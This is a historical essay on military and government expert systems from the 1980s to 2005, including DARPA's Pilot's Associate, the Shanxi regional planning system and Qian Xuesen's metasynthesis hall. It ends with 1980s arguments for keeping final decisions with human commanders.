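The Army's project, AirLand Battle Management, came later and was named after the doctrine for fighting a war in Europe. It was supposed to cut the time a corps staff needed to prepare a battle plan from about three days to two hours. The 97 percent reduction that appears in descriptions of the project was this goal, not a measured result.

One expert system would help a corps plan its movements, a second would do the same for a division, and a third would plan the corps's artillery fire. A related program, TEMPLAR, would help NATO plan air missions in central Europe. The Army agreed in 1985 to pay part of the cost, and it set up groups at several bases to collect knowledge from its specialists. As at Pearl Harbor, users would get prototypes as soon as they were ready.

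Marsh describes a year-long trial, with an Army unit and for DARPA, of ANALYST, a MITRE program for interpreting the situation on a battlefield. MITRE had planned to improve the program's knowledge base at a garrison, but the test site changed, so MITRE had to try to use the unfinished program in operations. The program needed a better interface, and the trial led MITRE to make major changes to the software.

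Ari Zymelman, who reported on the experiment for MITRE, still thought that taking an incomplete program into the field had helped. Soldiers had little incentive to fill a blank machine with their knowledge, but they would readily correct one that was wrong. Zymelman also came to doubt that software could replace the knowledge engineer, at least at the start, because even bright and well-educated soldiers needed someone to help them put their expertise into words. This made the interviewing program on the *Carl Vinson* look less promising, although it was meant to learn with use.

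MITRE also gave up trying to capture the knowledge of some lower-ranking soldiers who did their jobs better than officers but could not explain how. The knowledge base therefore represented the people who could best describe the work, even when others did it better. An officer reading a clear explanation from such a system would have no way to tell that better knowledge had been left out.

Roland and Shiman report that a version of ANALYST built for an Army division received enthusiastic reviews. The whole project, AirLand Battle Management, also survived better than most after Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted that AI was ready for such uses, cut the office's AI and application budgets. He appears to have spared AirLand Battle Management partly because the Army was so keen on it and was due to take it over by 1990.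 The handover is good evidence that the Army wanted the system, but it does not show that a corps could now plan a battle in two hours.

### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was to be a kind of electronic crew member for a single-seat fighter. Its design had five expert systems. One monitored the aircraft's equipment, another assessed the situation outside, and two planned the mission and the tactics. The fifth managed communication with the pilot, who would be able to give about fifty short spoken commands in a noisy cockpit.

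The main difficulty had already appeared in an earlier experiment. Marsh describes an expert system that the company Systran built for the F-16 fighter and demonstrated in a simulated cockpit. When the engine failed, the program detected it immediately but took thirty seconds to recommend the nearest airport. Systran's engineers also had trouble connecting such a program to the aircraft's other electronics.

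In February 1986 DARPA and the Air Force chose two teams to build the Pilot's Associate. Lockheed led the work on air-to-air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft led the work on attacking ground targets. Both companies paid half the cost themselves because they hoped the experience would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. Flight crews and AI researchers advised the project throughout.

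Lockheed gave its first major demonstration in March 1988, in a simulated cockpit. The system identified a stuck fuel valve and dealt with it, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evading a threat, and released flares. The computing for 30 minutes of flight took 180 minutes.

The developers did not regard this as a failure. They had not used the fastest machines available, and they expected computers to become several times faster within a few years. Their optimism was reasonable insofar as the system was only six times too slow. But that figure was an average. If the program ran quickly during a quiet cruise and slowly during an attack, a sixfold increase in speed might still leave the advice late when the pilot needed it.

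### Conflicting advice and the pilot's intent

When the developers combined the expert systems, the pilot also sometimes received conflicting advice, because each system had its own objective. Faster computers could not solve this problem.

Suppose a missile is approaching an aircraft that is short of fuel. The tactics system recommends a hard turn at full power, the mission planner recommends the most economical route home, and the equipment monitor recommends less power because a fuel valve has stuck. Each recommendation makes sense for that system's objective. The pilot has only a few seconds to weigh them, whereas a staff officer could take ten minutes.

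The right way to resolve the conflict depends on what the pilot is trying to do, so neither system should always have priority. A pilot might risk running out of fuel to escape a missile, but not to pursue a distant target. Lockheed's team therefore developed a "plan and goal graph" to infer the pilot's intentions.

Such a graph links broad goals to the plans that could achieve them, and each plan to smaller goals and finally to actions. The program works up the graph from what the pilot does, looking for a plan that would explain it. In the invented case, it might work like this:

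1. The pilot turns hard. This could be part of escaping the missile or of attacking another aircraft.
2. The pilot releases flares, which fits escaping but not attacking.
3. The program concludes that the pilot is trying to escape. It displays the advice on tactics first and holds back the advice on saving fuel.

MYCIN's explanation facility had helped the user understand the program's reasoning, while the plan and goal graph was meant to help the program follow the user's. This was useful in a cockpit because the pilot did not have to stop and type a question. It also gave the program a new kind of influence, because the pilot could reject any advice on the screen but could not reject or question advice that the program had held back. If the pilot had released the flares by mistake, the program might infer the wrong plan and hold back the warning about fuel.

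In November 1989 Lockheed gave another successful demonstration, in which the system could reason with less perfect sensor data. The Air Force then tried to prepare it for realistic combat. According to the Good Science Project, the developers found that the system could not reliably recognise some manoeuvres by other aircraft or predict where these would lead. This undermined the rest of its advice, since the program could not apply even a good rule for avoiding an attack if it did not recognise the attack.

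In a 1991 paper that the Good Science Project quotes, Captain Sheila Banks, the Air Force's chief engineer on the project, and Major Carl Lizza, its program manager, wrote that the project had "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". It lacked adequate methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for modelling the pilot, and it lacked suitable development tools. It also lacked good techniques for verification (checking that the software did what its designers intended) and validation (showing that its advice was good in the conditions in which pilots would use it).

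Without validation, the Air Force could not know when pilots should trust the system. A few successful simulated flights cover a tiny fraction of possible combat situations, and an expert system that performs well in those flights may still perform badly in the next situation it meets. Leaving the final choice to the pilot does not remove this problem, because a pilot with a few seconds to act has little time to check the advice.

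Banks and Lizza thought the project had done what Cooper wanted from an application, because it had revealed gaps for researchers to fill. The result was less satisfactory for the Air Force as a customer. DARPA and the Air Force got some useful components, but the project ended before the Pilot's Associate became part of an operational aircraft.

### Why the fleet got a working system and the pilots did not

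Roland and Shiman attribute much of the Navy's success to the close involvement of future users. They contrast it with the driverless vehicle, which the Army had not asked for and DARPA cancelled in 1988. User involvement does not fully explain what happened to the Pilot's Associate, which the Air Force wanted, helped to run and supplied with flight crews to advise the developers. Support from users was probably necessary, but it was not enough.

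The type of involvement may have mattered more than the amount. Officers at Pearl Harbor tried FRESH on the problems they had to solve that week, and could compare its answers with their own. Flight crews could judge the Pilot's Associate in simulated combat, but the developers had to construct the situations, including the enemy's behaviour. If the simulated enemy was unrealistic, the advice could work better, and crews could rate it more highly, than in a real fight.

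Time pressure also affected how much users could correct. A fleet planner who received a poor recommendation after ninety minutes could look at the schedule, ask another question or call the ship. If FRESH had left out the weather, someone on the staff had a fair chance of noticing. A pilot could not check advice this way during an attack, so although both could formally refuse it, the planner had more real control. The pilot's system also had to be right much more often before it was worth having.

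The data for fleet scheduling were also easier to interpret. Ships reported their own faults, and headquarters knew their positions and commitments. The Pilot's Associate had to infer what another aircraft was doing from imperfect sensor data, and that aircraft's pilot might be trying to deceive it. The Navy's shipboard system was in between, since it had information about friendly ships but also had to recognise threats.

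These differences bear on the argument between Kahn and Cooper. Because of budget cuts in 1986, the battle management projects did not get the new parallel computers they had expected, but FRESH, which used mostly existing technology, was in routine use the following year. The Pilot's Associate depended more heavily on advances that nobody could schedule, and an eager customer was not enough to produce them. Roland and Shiman conclude that Kahn was more realistic in holding that the state of the technology would determine which applications were possible.

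Salisbury's shorter account focuses on the larger disappointment, DARPA's failure to create a general expert system that developers could adapt to many tasks. Roland and Shiman agree that this effort failed, but they count the Navy's planning systems among the program's successes, along with DART, a logistics planning tool that the military used in the 1991 Gulf War.

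## Expert systems for government planning in China, 1985 to 2005

In December 1985, China's State Science and Technology Commission and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, agreed to build a planning system for the government of Shanxi, a coal-rich province in northern China. It was to be much broader than the advisory systems DARPA was then funding for fleets and pilots. Soviet planners had wanted to automate the expert part of planning but had mostly automated simple calculations. The Shanxi team tried to combine such calculations with specialists' rules. Kurt Fedra, who led the team, had worked on the earlier prototype for officials regulating dangerous chemicals.

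### Plenty of coal and little water

*Expert Systems for Integrated Development* (Fedra, Li and colleagues, 1987) described Shanxi province's problem after the first year of work. Shanxi had 26 million people and about 200 billion tonnes of proven coal reserves. Its mines produced 210 million tonnes in 1985, which *Interactive Energy Demand Analysis* (Vallance and Weigkricht, 1990) estimated was about a quarter of China's output. The province aimed to quadruple its industrial and agricultural output between 1980 and 2000, which required growth of about 7.5 percent a year. It also planned to supply the rest of China with 270 million tonnes of coal and 30 terawatt-hours of electricity by the end of the century.

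Water was one obstacle. Rain and snow brought 83.5 billion cubic metres a year, but 69.3 billion evaporated, leaving 14.2 billion. (The 1987 report also gives this last figure as 142 billion, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Farming took about 70 percent of the water people used. Transport was another. The railways carried 138 million tonnes in 1983, of which 118 million were coal, and more coal piled up around the mines. The province was also short of skilled workers.

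These problems made it risky to pursue the coal target alone. Shanxi sold most of its coal to other provinces, although it could have earned more by turning some of it into chemicals and other products. But new industries would need capital and water, and mining more coal would strain the railways further.

The provincial government also controlled only part of the economy. In 1985 state mines produced 40 percent of the province's coal, provincial mines 20 percent, and collective and private mines 40 percent. State and provincial mines followed mandatory plans, while the others responded mainly to the market. Gosplan had bargained with ministries over its figures, but Shanxi's leaders also had to estimate what thousands of people outside the plan would do.

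China was already building a separate computer system for routine economic information. The Shanxi system was meant for unusual, long-range questions. Its designers wanted it to help leaders explore a problem and find new options, as well as choose between existing ones.

### Three layers of software

The top layer represented the whole provincial economy. It included input-output models, the type Gosplan had used, which divided the economy into from 3 to 56 sectors. The middle layer had more detailed models of particular sectors and resources, such as heavy industry, energy demand, river water and air pollution. The bottom layer consisted of databases of mines, factories, towns and other provinces.

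The designers wanted planners to use each layer to correct the others. A plan for new factories would provide a demand figure for the water model, which would trace the flow through the Fen River basin month by month and show where supply fell short. The planner could then change the factory plan or pay for better irrigation so that farms used less water.

One of the models of the whole economy was a simulator driven by rules. Fedra and colleagues wanted it because statistics could not predict how people would respond to policies that nobody had tried. The simulator stored each of 22 sectors as a frame, the type of record that KNOBS had used. Tables specified the direction and relative strength of each sector's effect on the others. The sectors communicated through a blackboard, the shared workspace that HASP had used. An invented run shows how it worked:

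1. The planner invests in coal mining.
2. The coal sector's rules turn this into higher output two years later. The sector posts a message to the railways, dated two years ahead.
3. When the simulated clock reaches that date, a scheduler delivers the message. The railway sector's rules turn the extra coal into congestion, and it posts messages to the industries that depend on the same lines.
4. The process continues until a set end date or until the planner stops it.

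The scheduler delivered messages with the same date in order of priority. In the 1987 design, the interests of the state, the province and the market could all affect this order, so two users who agreed on every economic fact could get different results by ranking those interests differently.

The hardest part was deciding how strong each effect should be. MYCIN's developers could test their rules on other patients, but the simulator's developers had only Shanxi's economic history to learn from. The later version of the simulator had a graphical editor for changing the tables. As in the Ukrainian planning system, a planner could use the editor to correct a bad assumption or to justify a favoured investment.

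Another program, REPLACE, searched for sites for new industry. Its developers wrote it in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for cases that satisfy them. REPLACE matched a project's needs with each county's properties and checked whether the project met the county's requirements. For example, a power station might need a railway and 20 million cubic metres of water a year. A county with both might still be unsuitable if its air was already badly polluted and it could accept only cleaner plants.

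REPLACE listed feasible sites for facilities ranging from coal mines to hospitals. A planner could, in principle, find out why a county was missing from the list by looking for the requirement it had failed. But the system would not exclude a county for being on a fault line unless someone had entered a rule about earthquakes.

The energy model, MAED-BI, left even more to the planner, who had to specify which goods the province would make, on what scale and with which technologies. The model adjusted the plan if it was technically inconsistent, then calculated how much energy, water, capital and skilled labour the plan would need. It did not forecast the future or look for the best plan.

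### Choosing among four coal projects

The model of heavy industry searched for good plans, but it used ten measures, and no plan was likely to be best on all of them. The aim was to maximize four, including the value of production and coal exports, and to minimize the other six, including cost, investment and pollution.

An invented example with three measures shows how the system dealt with this. The province can afford one of four projects:

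| Project | Revenue (million yuan a year) | Water use (million cubic metres a year) | Pollution (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 500 | 20 | 60 |
| Chemical plant | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| Mine extension | 300 | 5 | 40 |
| Coke ovens | 250 | 10 | 70 |

The program first removes any project that another one dominates. A project dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The mine extension earns more than the coke ovens, uses less water and causes less pollution, so the program removes the coke ovens. This step doesn't depend on whether the planner cares more about money or clean air.

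It can't eliminate any of the other three this way. The power station earns the most, the mine extension uses the least water, and the chemical plant pollutes the least.

The Shanxi system then prompted its users for targets. Its method, DIDASS, drew on "satisficing", an idea James March and Herbert Simon set out in 1958. In this view, people usually begin with a rough idea of what they want rather than an exact formula for trading one goal against another. They look for something close to what they want and change their targets as they learn what is possible.

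There are several ways to measure closeness. A simple one is to take the amount by which a project misses each target and divide it by the difference between the best and worst of the three remaining projects on that measure. The project's score is its largest miss, so a lower score is better. If the targets are revenue of 500, water use of 20 and pollution of 50, the power station misses only the pollution target. It misses by 10, and the three projects range from 20 to 60, so its score is 10/40, or 0.25. The table gives the scores for this planner and two others:

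| Targets (revenue, water, pollution) | Power station | Chemical plant | Mine extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 20, 50 | **0.25** | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 350, 10, 40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | **0.25** |
| 400, 25, 20 | 1.00 | **0.20** | 0.50 |

Each planner gets a different recommendation from the same facts about the projects because the first wants revenue, the second is worried about water, and the third wants cleaner air. More data would not settle their disagreement, since they already agree on those facts.

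This is a technical reason why the program could not make the choice alone. Fedra and colleagues likewise explained that models with several criteria could not automatically produce a single best plan, and that the user had to help weigh the objectives. The government could have entered one permanent set of targets and let the program choose every project, but the people who set those targets would have made much of the decision in advance.

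Even dividing by the range involves a judgment, because it treats 200 million yuan of revenue as equivalent to 25 million cubic metres of water. In a province as dry as Shanxi, a planner might think the water is worth far more.

Removing the coke ovens is also safe only if the table includes everything that matters. Suppose the ovens would employ 3,000 villagers and the mine extension 400. If jobs are added as a fourth measure, the mine extension no longer dominates the coke ovens, and they return to the list. A leader who saw only the three remaining projects might never learn that the ovens had been an option.

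The program was still useful, especially with longer lists. One screen in the 1987 report shows a comparison of 243 alternatives on ten criteria, which would be hard to do by hand. The industrial model also displayed the best value any plan could reach on each criterion taken separately. This could stop a planner from setting impossible targets, but it might also encourage one to ask for more coal exports simply because the screen showed they were possible.

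### What the team installed in Shanxi

*Decision Support and Information Systems for Regional Development Planning* (Fedra, Weigkricht and Winkelbauer, 1992) reports that the team installed the system in Shanxi in July 1988. It had 16 main modules and more than 120,000 lines of code. Chinese researchers had written several of the modules, including models of transport and coal mining. One of their programs, CONFRES, divided investment between the cities and the countryside using cooperative game theory, which studies how parties can share the gains from working together.

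The developers called the result an "operational prototype". Most of its menus were still in English, though they planned to change them to Chinese. The models had come from different places and needed data in different forms. The industrial and water models used different sets of sites, which limited how closely the team could connect them. A planner could open both from one menu, but the designers had not completed the exchange they wanted between layers.

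Some people in Shanxi learned to use the system. Two to four Chinese scholars at a time had worked on it at IIASA, for stays of three months to a year, and the team held a workshop and a training seminar when it installed the software. Fedra and colleagues described the project as a learning process for both its government users and its developers.

There is much less evidence that the system affected policy. The 1992 account says that the regional government in Shanxi "was to" use it for development planning, and describes the lessons of its first applications as still to come. It names no official who consulted the system and no plan, investment or site that anyone chose with its help.

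The system may still have had some influence, since officials could have used it without telling Vienna. It was supposed to assist five-year planning, and a new national plan began in 1991. A historian with access to the province's drafts could check whether the planners changed any figures after running the models. FRESH left clearer evidence of use because the Pacific Fleet relied on it every day to monitor ships, whereas a province makes a new plan only every five years.

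### Qian Xuesen's workshop hall

Its designers modelled the Shanxi software on a team of experts led by a systems analyst, with models and databases in place of the experts. Qian Xuesen, the leading figure in Chinese systems science, wanted human experts to take part in every analysis.

Qian had helped develop rocketry in the United States before returning in 1955 to China, where he worked on missiles. *Soft OR in China* (Li and Zhu, 2013), a critical history of Chinese operations research, credits him with setting up the country's first operations research team in 1956. In the 1980s he turned to what he called open complex giant systems, such as an economy. These systems have a great many parts of different kinds, arranged in levels, and they exchange energy, materials and information with their surroundings.

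In 1990 Qian and two colleagues argued that scientists could not understand an open complex giant system by taking it apart and studying the pieces. The abstract of their later English version, which appears in P2P Foundation's *Methodology for the Study of Open Complex Giant System*, calls their method, metasynthesis, "the only feasible alternative". Metasynthesis starts with experts' informal judgments and uses data and models to turn them into quantitative hypotheses. The experts compare the results with their experience, revise the hypotheses and try again.

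In 1992, Qian proposed a place to do this, called the "hall for workshop of metasynthetic engineering" (HWMSE). *Knowledge System Construction and Knowledge Creation in HWMSE* (Yu and Zhou, 2005) describes its three parts: a computer system, a group of experts from different fields, and a store of knowledge that both can use. The computers handle work that people can specify formally, such as calculation, searching and storage. The experts handle unstructured work, including forming new ideas and judging whether a result makes sense.

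Yu and Zhou argued that people and computers working together under human direction would understand a complex system best, and that a computer alone would do worst. They based this ranking on a theory of human thinking and did not test it by comparing groups. They also thought that ordinary meetings of economists achieved little, because participants arrived with conflicting forecasts drawn from different data and theories and had no common basis for finding out why they disagreed.

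The hall was supposed to provide that basis. Suppose that economists want to know how an epidemic will affect the year's growth. (The figures are invented.)

1. A tourism specialist expects hotels, restaurants and airlines to lose half their business for three months.
2. The database shows that these businesses produce 4 percent of national income. The model multiplies 4 percent by a half and by a quarter of a year, and gets a loss of 0.5 percent.
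3. A public health specialist thinks that people will stay at home for six months. The model doubles the loss to 1 percent.
4. The experts now know that their disagreement is about how long the fear will last. They look for evidence from earlier epidemics and run the model again.

The model shows which of the experts' assumptions matter, although it cannot predict how frightened people will be. An expert can also tell the others about something the rules leave out, which a MYCIN user could not do, but the hall's model might still have no place for the new fact.

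The hall also used formal methods for reaching agreement. In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's answers before revising their own. In the analytic hierarchy process, they compare options or goals two at a time, and the computer converts the comparisons into weights. These methods can show where a group disagrees, but they can also produce a single figure that hides the disagreement from the leader who receives it, as the weights behind the KGB's VRYAN score may have done.

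Yu and Zhou proposed keeping records of each discussion, each expert's contributions and the results of past policies, so that later groups could learn from them. If the records included each expert's opinion before and after the model ran, they would also show how much the model had changed that opinion.

### The macroeconomic project

The method's largest trial began in 1999, when China's National Natural Science Foundation started a four-year project to build a prototype hall for decisions about the national economy. According to Li and Zhu, the project cost five million yuan and involved more than 60 researchers from 14 institutes.

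Gu and Tang (2005), in *Meta-synthesis approach to complex system modeling*, describe two problems that the project's leaders and advisers raised at the start: how to combine the opinions of experts who disagreed strongly, and how to combine existing models when none of them fitted a new problem. The Shanxi team had run into the second problem when it tried to connect models with incompatible data.

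Yu and Zhou's group, which worked on the economic content, prepared separate procedures for forecasting, evaluating policies and building models, with people and computers sharing the work at every step. The researchers then tried the prototype on a real problem, the effect of the 2003 SARS epidemic on China's growth. In September 2003, after the project had formally ended, they demonstrated it at IIASA to specialists from Europe, North America and Japan.

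The team also reported its conclusions to Jiang Zemin, then China's president. According to Li and Zhu, the report and the demonstration received "positive comments". Reporting to the president gave the team a better chance to influence policy than the Shanxi system is known to have had, but the comments do not show that he or anyone else changed a policy.

The project's members differed in how much they claimed for it. Yu and Zhou wrote that their work was in practical use in macroeconomic analysis, but they named no policy that had come from it. Gu and Tang were more cautious. Li and Zhu quote their admission that "satisfying and convincing results have not yet been gained", and concluded that the effect on the economy was unknown. These statements can all be true, because analysts may use a model regularly without changing what the government does.

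### Doubts about metasynthesis

Li and Zhu report that some people inside the project called it "the emperor's new clothes". Computer equipment and software took the largest share of the budget in such projects, and Li and Zhu thought an impressive screen could make a finding look more scientific than it was. Any computer adviser carries this risk, but it is greater when the audience is a national leader with little time to examine the model.

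They mainly objected that metasynthesis treats disagreement as a lack of information. It brings together experts with different knowledge, as if a good enough discussion would lead them to the same answer. This may work for the epidemic, because everyone wants to know how long people will stay at home. It works less well for the four coal projects, where a farmer who needs the water and a ministry that needs the electricity may understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

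Specialists took part in the hall, and Li and Zhu objected that it had no place for the people whom a policy would affect. Human direction therefore meant direction by experts and, above them, political leaders. Having a distinguished scientist involved had not protected earlier calculations from politics. Li and Zhu recalled that during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of the late 1950s that led to a catastrophic famine, Qian had signed articles that appeared to prove that Mao's impossible targets for farm output could be met.

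Li and Zhu had each helped to develop a rival method, so they were not neutral critics. Zhu's method, *wuli–shili–renli*, considers human relations as well as physical facts and ways to organise work. Its developers had found that officials often rejected technically sound advice because it conflicted with aims they had not disclosed. Li's method gives each group with a stake in a policy its own team of analysts, so that weaker groups can also collect evidence and argue their case. Researchers had used it in public hearings on prices. For the coal projects, this would mean asking the farmers and the villagers for their targets before the program compared the options, although someone in government would still have to choose an option.

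Supporters of metasynthesis blame its limited use on other causes. In a review of the field, *Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering*, Wang, Zheng and Liu (2021) report some successful applications and list Chinese research that includes studies of price subsidies and wages and a version of the method for military strategy. They attribute the method's limited spread to poor understanding and inadequate technology, and think recent progress in AI has made it attractive again. *From Metasynthesis to Emergent Engineering*, a preprint from June 2026, also points to a lack of computing tools and revisits Qian's ideas in light of large AI models.

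Better computers would have helped to combine models that did not fit together, the second problem that Gu and Tang described. They would have helped less with the conflict between the farmer and the ministry. A faster program could compare thousands of coal projects instead of four, but someone would still have to decide how much water the province should give up for a million yuan.

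## Reasons for leaving decisions to people, as given in the 1980s

While DARPA's contractors were building FRESH for the Pacific Fleet and the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, American officers at staff colleges and graduate schools were studying how much to leave to such programs. Most wanted to use expert systems but have a person make the final choice. Some of their reasons depended on the weaknesses of the programs of the time. The objection that a program lacked common sense, for example, would no longer be convincing if its advice were reliably better than an officer's own judgment. The objection that a machine cannot be held responsible for a death might still apply even then.

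Leaving decisions to people also risked delay. *An Integrated Plan for Human Performance Enhancement in C2 Operations* (Fineberg, 1984) reported the views of a panel that the Army Research Institute gathered to plan ten years of research on command. The panel expected fast, scattered fighting in Europe in the 1990s, with staffs too slow to analyse the battle, compare plans and assign targets. It proposed "low-level" expert systems based on the rules that human experts used. High-level planning systems also came up, but they were not on the panel's final list of technologies. The panel also wanted research on the social and organisational effects of whatever aids the Army adopted.

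### Twenty rules after a year

Eight lieutenant colonels at the Army War College served as the experts for a corps planning system that the Army's Communications-Electronics Command was developing, and found that a knowledge base grows slowly (Back, Barbone and colleagues, 1987, in *Artificial Intelligence*). They thought the finished program might well contain between 20,000 and 50,000 rules, but quoted an estimate that a hand-built expert system might have twenty rules after its first year.

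At that rate, writing 20,000 rules would take a thousand years. The work would presumably speed up, and the officers came to think that eight to twelve years might be reasonable. Reaching the lower figure of 20,000 in twelve years would still require nearly 1,700 new rules a year, and reaching the higher figure in eight years would require more than 6,000 a year.

The interviews show why progress was slow. The knowledge engineers gave the officers an imaginary corps offensive in West Germany and questioned each step of their planning. A small decision, such as choosing the zone in which a division would operate, could lead to a long discussion. The officers could easily explain official doctrine, but their accounts of their own thinking beyond it were vague and differed from one another. The officers were also students who left when their course ended each year, so the engineers had to start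 again with new experts.

Even a complete knowledge base would need updating. One of the officers considered using a computer to find the best route for an attack. He thought it could do this if it had enough information about the unit, its vehicles, the ground and the enemy. But someone would have to keep all this information current during a battle, and the programmers would have to anticipate every question the program should ask.

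These are objections to a way of building programs. They would no longer apply if someone found an easier way to obtain and update the knowledge, and they are not reasons to reject good advice from a program that already exists.

The same officer also objected that the right military decision is sometimes illogical, so a computer working by logic would never reach it. But a surprising plan can be logical. Suppose a commander attacks across a marsh because the enemy has left it undefended. A program with rules only about vehicle speed will reject the marsh, while one that also has rules about where the enemy expects an attack may recommend it. The first program is missing a rule, just as the ship program had no rule about the storm.

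### Fire support and the limits of the rules

Marine officers Albano and Gearhart (1988) studied the narrower problem of coordinating artillery, aircraft and naval guns to support ground troops. In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *An Initial Study Examining the Feasibility of Expert System Technology*, they argued that this work would soon be too much for tired people under pressure. They called an expert system a necessity rather than a luxury, but wanted it to recommend solutions while a Marine made the decisions.

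Albano and Gearhart thought the task suited an expert system because the Marine Corps had already set out its steps in flow charts, and because enough experienced people could supply the rules. A list of munitions and their ranges is finite and easy to check. They admitted that terrain, weather and the enemy's intentions would be harder to model, but thought developers could do it well enough. They did not build or test a program to confirm this.

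In the 1980s, the case for keeping a person in charge rested partly on familiar weaknesses of expert systems, such as rigid rules and a lack of common sense. Another argument was that when a machine did make a mistake, it could be much larger than a human one. Better programs could remove most of these objections.

They also warned that commanders who always followed a program would become predictable to the enemy. If a program always assigns aircraft to bridges and artillery to road junctions, an enemy who notices can put anti-aircraft guns at the bridges. Advice that is best for each target separately may still be bad as a policy. A better program could account for the enemy's learning and vary its recommendations, so technology could remove this objection too, but only if the designers judged the advice over a whole campaign.

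Albano and Gearhart also worried that officers would lose their skill, a risk that would grow as programs improved. A fire support officer who corrects poor advice every day gets plenty of practice, but one who accepts good advice for two years gets very little and may be unable to take over when the computer breaks down. They believed that training could prevent this. If so, the risk is a reason for officers to make some decisions unaided in exercises, but not for them to make every decision in war.

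### Airlift and the missing data links

In *Applicability of Artificial Intelligence to the Global Decision Support System*, Blanchet (1987) asked whether the Air Force should add AI to a computer network that its Military Airlift Command was installing. The command flew American troops and equipment around the world, and the network linked its headquarters with four subordinate headquarters, so that when one of them recorded an aircraft's departure, the others saw it too. Blanchet, a major who had flown transport aircraft and helped write software for an airlift command post, found adding AI technically feasible but "operationally impractical" for the time being.

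The network was a response to command and control problems during the American invasion of Grenada in 1983. Blanchet thought the most urgent need was still a portable computer that could connect to it from the site of an operation. Without one, headquarters might have old information about the airfield that mattered most. An expert system at headquarters would have had the same problem, however good its rules were.

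Travis Air Force Base in California had shown that a simple computer link, without artificial intelligence, could help ground teams plan their work. During exercises, the base sent ordinary Zenith computers with the teams that controlled aircraft on the ground. Travis recorded passengers as they were processed for departure and sent the list ahead. In almost all cases, the team at the other end knew who was coming before the aircraft took off.

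Poor data links are a weak reason for leaving a decision to a person, because a person at headquarters depends on the same links as the program. They are a reason to prefer a person only if that person has another source, such as a telephone call to the airfield, or is at the airfield. In that case, the argument supports moving the decision closer to the events, and it would be much weaker once the program received the same information.

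Blanchet wanted to hold off on AI until there were better methods of building knowledge bases, computers that could do several things at once, more programmers and a group of Air Force people who understood the technology. He expected all of these to come in time. He also had in mind using the program to sort incoming messages. The network handled messages in order of arrival, so a routine summary could come up before news of an aircraft on fire. Simple rules could find messages that had urgent markings or mentioned damage or injuries, and put them first.

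The expert system was meant to "monitor" the network without running it, but a commander with time to read only ten of fifty messages would act on the ten the program ranked highest.

### How would anyone know that the advice was better?

Blanchet also noted that there were few independent ways to check whether an AI program's conclusions were reasonable. Gozzo (1985) raised the same problem for missile defence in an Air Force thesis, *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative*, which drew on about forty interviews with people in defence organisations. Gozzo concluded that developers could always verify a program against problems they had defined, but that nobody knew how to validate AI software, or even ordinary software, for a missile defence system.

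Most of the people interviewed had worked in AI or battle management for three years or less, and only one had a degree in AI, so the interviews are better evidence of opinion than of technical fact. But their view agrees with the experience of the Pilot's Associate managers, who also complained that they lacked validation methods.

Lack of validation differs from the other reasons because calling advice "reliably better" assumes that someone has measured its reliability. Even if a program were already better than the officer, the officer would be right to distrust it if nobody could show this. The reason disappears only when the advice is good and there is good evidence that it is.

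Such evidence takes many trials when mistakes are rare. If a program makes one disastrous error in every 1,000 decisions, the chance that it gets through 3,000 independent test cases without one is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. So a clean record in 3,000 cases is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, but only for cases like those in the test. An airlift command could gather that many cases from ordinary flights, but a corps could not gather them from wars.

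Back and colleagues were less worried about this. They expected users to notice when a bad rule produced a poor plan and to force the developers to remove it. That could work for faults that appear often in exercises, but it would work badly for a rule that matters only on the first day of a war.

Sabotage is even harder to detect by testing. Blanchet pointed out that a programmer could hide a single line that erased all the files when someone loaded a particular war plan, and he gave an example of the code. The program would work perfectly until then, so its past performance would give no sign of the danger. He recommended that people inspect the code regularly until an expert system could help them do it.

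### Who answers for the decision

The most direct argument from principle was about responsibility. The official American definition of command and control, which both Gozzo and Fineberg quoted, describes authority exercised "by a properly designated commander". Under that definition, a program could advise or carry out instructions but not command, however good its advice was.

Albano and Gearhart argued in moral terms that a machine cannot be accountable for its actions. They quoted K. G. Corkindale, a specialist in the design of equipment for human use, who held that "responsibility can be assigned to men only". They concluded that a person should make the final decision at critical points and always be able to override the machine.

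Corkindale's own reason for leaving decisions to people was that an inappropriate response could have extremely serious consequences. This is partly an argument about error. If the machine made fewer serious errors than the person, the same concern for consequences would favour the machine. There would still be a need for someone who can explain the decision, face an inquiry and accept punishment if it was reckless.

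However good the advice became, a person would still have to be responsible for the decision, but responsibility alone does not require that person to choose every target. Commanders already answer for decisions they leave to subordinates. A general could similarly answer for the decision to use a program, the limits placed on it and the failure to stop it when it went wrong. To be responsible in this way, the general would need real authority over the program.

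A program's good record could push officers towards accepting its advice. Suppose its casualty estimates have been better than the staff's for years. If soldiers are lost, a commander who followed the program can point to its record, but one who rejected its advice will have to explain why. Commanders may therefore accept recommendations they privately doubt, which increases the program's influence even though they keep the final choice.

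One of the War College officers came close to a stronger principle when he wrote that it was hard to leave an action that might cost lives under the control of a "non-thinking machine". Some people believe that only a person who understands what death means should order it, and they would object even if the machine saved lives on average. But the officer himself called the feeling an "emotional block" to the technology, and suggested that machines able to learn and think might be one way past it.

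He thought the more likely solution was to have people review the machine's decisions, but he saw a practical problem with that too. The computer was mainly meant to analyse more information with fewer people in less time. If the program had to keep stopping for a commander to check and correct it, the process might take longer than the old one. For the time being, he preferred programs that helped people make decisions.

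Another reason of principle, separate from responsibility, was that people had to choose the aims. In the Shanxi planning system, someone had to weigh revenue against water and clean air. A program could predict the result of every plan perfectly and still leave that choice open.

### The staff's own interest

A few passages in these studies suggest that advisers' interest in keeping their work affected attitudes to expert systems. To explain why some experts were reluctant to reveal how they worked, Blanchet retold the story of a company expert whose job turned out to fit into a few guidelines. The man was embarrassed, and upset that a handful of rules could replace him.

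This concerns one employee of a company, so it is weak evidence about military staffs. Albano and Gearhart expected users to be reluctant to adopt an expert system, but they blamed a general dislike of technological change. In the War College study, one officer wrote that the newness of AI frightened many military leaders or put them off. None of the three studies describes staff who opposed a program in order to protect their jobs.

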